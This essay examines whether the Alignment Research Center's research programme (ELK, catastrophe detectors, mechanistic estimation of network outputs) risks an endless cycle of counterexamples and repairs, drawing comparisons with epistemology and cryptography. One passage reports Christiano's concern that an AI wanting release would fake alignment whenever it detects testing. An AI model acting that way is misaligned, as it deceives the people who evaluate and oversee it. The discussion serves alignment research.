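Commenting on a later post of Christiano's about telling an AI's good reasons from its bad ones, Charlie Steiner suggested that researchers have an advantage over philosophers because they can replace an impossible request with a possible one. If no AI could tell the two kinds of reasons apart even in principle, he asked, how can people? And if people can't, perhaps their request makes no sense. Researchers could then ask for something else, such as an AI that connects a confused human concept to several models of the world and acts cautiously on an average of them. Steiner thought it was too early, though, to call any of Christiano's problems impossible.

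Epistemologists have much less of this freedom to change the question, because a philosopher who does so is no longer explaining knowledge. ARC has changed its question twice. The ELK report set aside questions without a clear answer, and ARC later turned from training AI systems to answer questions towards estimating what networks do.

The new question may leave out what made the old one important. A mathematician who proves Euler's formula for simple polyhedra can ignore picture frames, but an AI developer cannot ignore the systems it is about to release. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan for outperforming random testing, the developer first builds a "catastrophe detector", perhaps out of many copies of an existing AI, that classifies each output as catastrophic or not. The developer then searches for inputs that lead the model to set off the detector, and trains the model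 not to set it off. A good estimate of how often the detector would go off is only as useful as the detector is accurate. Winer calls the question of what to align an AI to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. ARC has made one part of its problem exact, but it may have moved some of the vagueness into the question of what counts as catastrophic.

### What experiments can settle

A survey can show whether people say Henry knows that he is looking at a barn, but not whether he does know it. By contrast, researchers can check a claim about what training produces, because they can train a network and examine the result.

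In 2026 Anthropic reported experiments in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked in situations unlike those the agents had used to develop it, and on a model 4.5 times as large. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team also turned to problems on which experiments can measure progress, giving up ambitious reverse-engineering of networks' inner workings.

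Such results can end an argument that would otherwise continue indefinitely, at least about today's models. They are weaker evidence about far more capable models, which was Demski's worry. Christiano adds that an AI that wanted to be released as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. If so, whenever the AI can tell that it is being tested, a good experimental result is open to the same doubt as a good score in training.

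### Has ARC met the conditions for an ending?

Cycles in other fields ended more easily when people agreed on what counted as a counterexample, had something beyond the latest counterexample to guide repairs, and could change what they were trying to define. ARC has always been able to change what it is trying to define. But it had no agreement on what counted as a counterexample in 2022, when its own researchers judged the ELK proposals by thinking of ways they might fail.

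In ARC's 2026 contest, the target is a number, the average output of an untrained network over random inputs. Entrants submit an algorithm that estimates this average from the parameters of the network, which has eight hidden layers of 256 units each (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The later rounds offer at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants are trying to improve on ARC's own method. According to Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, that method produces an estimate without running the network, and for wide networks it is more accurate than random testing, both in theory and in practice. Hilton compares the whole project to a proof by induction in which untrained networks are part of the base case, and he expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

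In December 2026, a counterexample disproved one of ARC's conjectures. ARC's matching sampling principle requires a mechanistic estimate to be at least as good as random testing, and ARC had conjectured that one could always do slightly better. With random testing, the squared error after *t* tests is proportional to 1/*t*, so the sum of these errors over all *t* is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always keeps this sum finite. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that this is true in several special cases, such as estimating how many of the possible assignments satisfy a random logical formula, but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found both the counterexample and the disproof. The result does not affect the matching sampling principle.

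In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, the human judges often disagreed about the models' counterexamples. The OpenAI model's counterexample, by contrast, was to an exact mathematical claim, and nobody had to decide whether it was plausible. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of claim, though the OpenAI model was also newer than those in the experiment.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to make its basic beliefs exact in the same way. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has an informal principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a formal version for a restricted setting "so that we can at least ask whether or not it's true".

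Guidance for repairs is harder to find. ARC believes that when a network behaves in a way that ARC's estimates do not predict, some structure in the network must be responsible, and that pointing it out would correct the estimate. This would show where each failure comes from, as Cauchy's proof did for the formula about polyhedra. But Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and he writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, also recommends three critical posts by a former ARC colleague, David Matolcsi, on the obstacles to finding and using explanations.

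Even a theorem about networks would cover only the situations its assumptions describe, and breakers could challenge those assumptions. Security proofs in cryptography have a similar limit. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Wei Dai asked why the history of cryptography did not make Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano replied that for almost any practical system with a security proof, a layperson with some theoretical background could quickly describe attacks the proof does not cover.

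### What would a cycle look like?

The history of epistemology suggests some warning signs, though applying them to ARC means extrapolating to a very different field. One is that proposals get longer without getting better. Some ELK entrants put successive limits on a reporter's answers, which resembled Lehrer and Paxson's clauses. Length alone proves little, since Euler's formula also gained conditions, but it is a bad sign when a new clause handles only the counterexample that prompted it.

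Another is that the same counterexample keeps coming back. Shah told Christiano that one of Christiano's later arguments against iterated amplification, a method in which AI assistants help people to judge an AI's work, was essentially an objection that people had made years before, using the example of translation between two languages by helpers who each know only one of them. Christiano answered that he had probably always been able to tell a story in which the method failed, and that there is no clean line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it. This makes it hard to say whether researchers are improving a proposal or starting again. The human simulator has also come back as a counterexample to one ELK strategy after another. Recurrence can be useful if somebody turns it into a general result, as Zagzebski did for definitions of knowledge, but it is worrying if the only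 response is another repair.

The lack of a theorem was a fair criticism of the ELK work, but ARC now has theorems about untrained networks and has reported progress on trained networks with two layers. It still has to show that its results extend beyond such simple cases. Winer's test is whether ARC can produce a fully understood example of structure, and the period in which Christiano thought a failure might become apparent ends in 2027. If 2027 ends without such an example and ARC responds by choosing yet another goal, its work will look much more like the search for a fourth condition.
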